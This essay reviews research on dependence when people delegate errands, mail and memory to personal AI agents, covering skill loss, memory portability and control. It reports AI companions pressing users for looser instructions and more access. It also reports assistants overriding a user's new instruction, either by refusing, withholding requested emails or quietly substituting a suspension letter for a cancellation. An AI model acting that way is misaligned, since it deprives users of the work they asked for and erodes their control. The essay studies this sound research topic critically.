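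But seeing the agent as independent can make a user less inclined to use her authority. One woman deleted much of her companion's instructions after it complained that they were too controlling. Another didn't want a camera in her home, but said she might reconsider if her companion strongly requested one. An agent that can argue for more access has some influence over its own limits, even if the user has the final say.

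A limit can also be weaker than it looks. Feng and colleagues inspected the code or documentation of twelve open-source projects and found that some enforce a user's refusal in software, while others only instruct the model to respect it. One assistant's prompt, for example, includes an instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined. A user can't tell from talking to the agent which kind of limit she has. These women could at least change their own systems, which most users of commercial agents can't do. The researchers didn't verify the women's accounts.

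A companion's independence is harder to reconcile with its user's responsibility for its mistakes. The woman with the timer also connected an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals, who were real people, partly so that she wouldn't have to read the letters. Feng and colleagues think that users needn't inspect everything a companion writes for itself, but should always be able to check and correct its records about them and its actions towards other people. If a letter upset one of the pen pals, the woman would be the obvious person to answer for it, but she might not know what it said.

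## Can the user still take the work back after months of delegation?

The woman whose companion writes to pen pals could disconnect its email tool at any time. She would then have to answer letters from people whose earlier letters she never read. She has the right and the technical means to end the delegation, but she may not be able to carry on the correspondence herself.

A user's right to revoke delegation comes from the law and the terms she agreed to. Her technical means are the settings and tokens she can use to shut the agent out of a mailbox. She has the practical ability to revoke if she can still get things done tolerably well without the agent, by doing them herself, asking another person or switching to a different agent.

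Long delegation may wear away this practical ability while leaving the right and the means intact. Suppose the traveller's agent has handled her trips, bills, calendar and most of her mail for a year, and a rival agent would save her an hour a month. If switching takes three hours, she recovers the time in three months. If a year of preferences and half-finished tasks has raised that to 40 hours, she needs more than three years, and she will probably keep the agent she has. Its maker can then raise the price or loosen its approval settings with less risk of losing her.

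### Does she forget how?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths. The study looked only at examinations done without the AI (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

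The AI may not have caused the drop. Zhou points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of colonoscopies at the centres also rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for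 differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change between the inexperienced doctors' first and last phases. Some of these doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the study tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the loss may fade once people work unaided again, and someone who stops using an agent would do worse for only a few weeks.

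Short experiments find an immediate drop in unaided performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems to solve. Some people had an AI assistant, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. In the second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, while those who never had it solved 77%. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, though they chose how to use the assistant. The session took about 15 minutes, and the researchers didn't test participants again. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like these don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

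Longer studies are more encouraging. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers. Senior lawyers who had used AI still had an advantage on a later task without it, while juniors had gained nothing on average. In another study, customer-support workers kept part of their productivity gain when their AI assistant was down.

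None of this work concerns personal errands, where the loss of skill could be larger or smaller. The Polish doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, whereas the traveller no longer books any flights, so she gets even less practice. But booking a flight is much easier than finding an adenoma, and someone who did it for 20 years can probably relearn it in one frustrating evening. The outlook is worse for a person who has had an agent since her first job and never learned to book flights herself. Medical educators have raised this problem about trainees, and Riva and colleagues relay the term "never-skilling" for it.

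She may also lose the ability to tell whether a fare is high or an insurance policy is worth having. Riva and colleagues predict that the abilities people need to supervise and replace an agent may be among the first to erode. That would matter more than forgetting how to use a booking site, because a user who can't recognize poor work sees less reason to end the delegation.

### Losing track of one's own affairs

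The traveller may remember how to pay a bill but not know which bills are due. She may not know that her phone contract renewed in March, or that the agent promised the conference organizers her slides by Friday.

People pick up much of this knowledge by doing small chores. Schiller and colleagues give the example of asking Siri when to leave for the next meeting, which spares the user from opening the calendar, the email with the address and the map. They grant that skipping these steps removes distractions. But the steps also show the user who else is coming and what the meeting is about.

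A complete log doesn't solve this. If the agent takes 30 actions a day, six months of work leaves about 5,400 entries, and reading them at ten seconds each takes 15 hours. A page listing each unfinished task, who else is involved and when it is due would be far more useful to her.

Other people may know more about her affairs than she does. The hotel has months of correspondence with the agent, and her colleagues are used to finding out within a minute when she is free. When she takes over, they will notice slower replies and may ask about arrangements she has never heard of. These difficulties give her a reason to reconnect the agent, even if nobody asks her to.

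### Habit

Liu and colleagues suggest that habit could keep a user from taking work back even when she could do it. People who see an AI finish tasks in seconds may come to expect that speed, so that doing a task unaided feels like more work than it used to. They then hand over the next one more readily, which strengthens the expectation. The researchers didn't test this mechanism, but they did find that people who had lost the assistant skipped more problems in the first fraction experiment (20% compared with 11%) and in a reading experiment (8% compared with 1%). The difference in the second fraction experiment could have been due to chance.

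Loss of confidence may also make it harder for users to take work back. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' views of AI dependence, participants who felt dependent commonly questioned their abilities. Their reports don't show that they had lost those abilities, but a person who believes she can't do the work may never try.

A person can almost entirely stop using control they still have. Wang and colleagues describe a driver who, after months of routinely using Tesla's Autopilot, had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds during 37 minutes of a fatal trip. A personal agent rarely puts anyone's life at risk, but its user has nothing like a steering wheel in front of her to remind her that she could take over.

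### A year of preferences in one company's hands

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that people who leave an AI after years with it lose its tailored memory and have to teach another system their preferences from scratch. The more personal the history, the harder it also is emotionally to leave.

Companies have noticed this, at least for users switching from a competitor. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* tells newcomers, "You've spent months teaching another AI how you work," and offers to bring that context across. The user pastes a prompt into her old assistant asking it to list everything it remembers about her, then pastes the answer into Claude. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls the import experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, which could include the traveller's dislike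 of busy streets.

Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar feature, which also accepts whole chat histories. As of April 2026, it wasn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Both methods require access to the old service, so a user should export her memory before closing the account.

An agent's notes may be less useful after they are moved to a different model. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small language models, Llama and Qwen, turn 48 invented histories into notes. Each model then answered 160 questions about each history, using either its own notes or the other model's.

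| Model answering | Correct with its own notes | Correct with the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38% | 48% |
| Qwen | 47% | 34% |

Llama did better with borrowed notes because Qwen had left out less. So a user who switches agents inherits the gaps in the old agent's notes, and the new agent can't fill them by rewriting those notes. Rewriting alone, whether of Llama's notes or Qwen's, did not bring the new agent to 90% of what it achieved with its own notes in any of the 48 histories. When Qwen could go back to the original history, it reached that level in 34 of 48. Llama never did, because it ran out of space before it finished.

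When the models stored facts in a fixed format instead of free-form notes, accuracy hardly changed when a different model had written them. Goyal and Ray had designed the format for the kinds of facts in the test, so it would probably work less well for a real person's untidy preferences. The loss of accuracy with free-form notes could affect even a user who never switches, since her provider may replace the model that wrote her agent's notes.

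*Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) uses an economic model to argue that making memory portable matters more than declaring that the user owns it, and that no established company will supply portability voluntarily. The second claim looks too strong, since Anthropic lets users copy their memories out. But this portability is limited, because copying the memories doesn't transfer the agent's logins, and the hotel will still write to the old agent's address.

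### When earlier conversations override a new instruction

A long history can also cause trouble for a user who stays. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied cases in which an assistant puts its picture of a user from earlier exchanges ahead of her current request. Yang collected 118 public reports of problems with how AI assistants used history or handled what users wanted. In one, an engineering student said an assistant refused to help choose electrical components when the student was logged in to an established account, but helped in detail when logged out.

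Yang then tested six models with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex. The executive discussed the removal with the model for ten rounds, then changed direction. In one case, the executive defended the removal throughout, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. The models supplied the requested message in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4. Yang also tested five models without the earlier conversation, and they fulfilled all 130 requests.

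Even when a model wrote the message, it often added something the executive hadn't asked for, such as an apology. This happened in 71 of the 197 messages. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses wrote the email as asked. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that only paused or delayed the plan to go public.

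The executive gave no reason for the change of mind, and a human colleague who had just heard ten rounds of argument against Alex might also have asked what had happened. Asking once is reasonable, but putting a different decision in the letter is much harder to defend.

Yang ran an experiment to see what people do when this happens, using 360 participants and an assistant with scripted replies. Each participant managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with the assistant on a letter recommending it to others. When a leading investor pulled out, all participants chose to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant responded in one of six ways.

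| Assistant's response | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation | Preferred to suspend when asked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 88% | 43% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the participant's own earlier reason | 47% | 47% | 65% |
| Reopened the decision without citing specifics | 55% | 55% | 57% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view first | 61% | 61% | 57% |
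| Openly resisted, citing their shared history | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment, without pointing out the change | 87% | 12% | 70% |

When the assistant resisted openly, participants could still change their earlier direction. Anyone who repeated the instruction got the cancellation letter at once, although many sent nothing. When the assistant instead swapped the cancellation letter for a suspension letter, 45 of 60 participants sent the wrong letter, and 11 of those 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Participants could ask for changes, but they got a correct letter only if they asked about the decision itself. Those who complained about the tone got the same suspension in tighter wording. Participants rated the assistant that swapped the letter as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that obeyed.

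The last column is harder to interpret. Even with the obedient assistant, 26 of 60 people ended up preferring to suspend, and at least 19 of them had already sent a cancellation. With imaginary money, people evidently changed their minds easily. They also couldn't edit the letter, though most real users could. The "history" in these experiments was a single session or conversation, so Yang treats the extension to memory built up over months as plausible but untested.

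If the pattern extends that far, it could affect what happens when a user takes work back. Suppose the traveller tells her agent that she will book her own trips from now on. A year of messages suggests that she hates booking trips, so the agent might tell the hotel that she is taking a short break from using an agent. She can avoid depending on its interpretation by removing its access in her account settings and writing to the hotel herself.

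### People have always had helpers

People have handed over skills for thousands of years, and most don't feel less free for it. Schiller and colleagues recall Plato's story of King Thamus, who was offered writing and called it "an elixir not of memory but of reminding". Few readers would give up writing, even though Thamus may have been right that people who write things down remember less. Maes said in 1997 that she would never fix her own car, and relying on a mechanic didn't put her in the mechanic's power.

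This reply is largely convincing for skills. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats delegation as harmless when the helper is reliable and the lost skill matters in only a few situations. Booking flights probably meets the second condition, but it is less certain that agents are reliable, given how often they overstepped in tests.

The reply works less well for knowledge and memory. A driver who falls out with her mechanic can take the car to another, who can inspect it. A new agent can't inspect what the old one knew unless the old agent's maker hands it over. A dispute with the mechanic also affects only the car, whereas a dispute with the agent's maker could interrupt the traveller's mail, money and calendar on the same day.

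A secretary of 20 years is a closer comparison, and employers find them hard to replace. But a secretary can spend the last two weeks training a successor, and the employer can call later to ask what was agreed with the hotel. Schiller and colleagues note that an AI assistant has no position of its own apart from its user's affairs. Once the traveller closes her account, she may have nobody to call. An agent could write a thorough handover in minutes, though, so a company that wanted to make leaving easy could provide a better handover than most departing secretaries do.

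### Remedies, tested and untested

Expiry dates help with forgotten permissions, but they do much less for a user who remembers the permission and feels she can't do without it, because she will renew it. Periodic renewal has the same weakness, even if she reads every request. A renewal request would give her more to consider if it listed the agent's open commitments, and more choice if it offered a one-week pause as well as renewal or refusal.

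None of the experiments above tested whether making permissions expire or require renewal reduces dependence. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would hand to an agent in hypothetical situations. It calls for studies that follow users over time to see whether they keep the same limits after delegation has gone well. Such a study could give some users expiring permissions and others permanent ones, then compare how well each group manages without the agent.

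Goyal and Ray tested the transfer of memory, but they used invented histories and small models. Their results support keeping the original conversations as well as the agent's summary. That archive would contain very private information, so the traveller would need to store it securely and delete what she no longer needs.

Most of the evidence on practice comes from education. Riva and colleagues describe a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, in which free access to an AI tutor lowered later exam results by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the harm. Riva and colleagues suggest that people who are still learning should attempt a task before the AI helps, and that organizations should measure what staff can do unaided, but they say both proposals still need validation. Hints are less suitable for a traveller who only wants a ticket.

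For errands, a temporary pause may be more practical. Riva and colleagues ask whether an organization's teams would perform as well as before if its assistant stopped working for a week, and a user could ask the same about herself. The traveller could pause her agent for a quiet week once a year and handle her own mail, bills and bookings. She would find out which passwords she has lost and which people write only to the agent, while she could still switch it back on and ask for the missing details.
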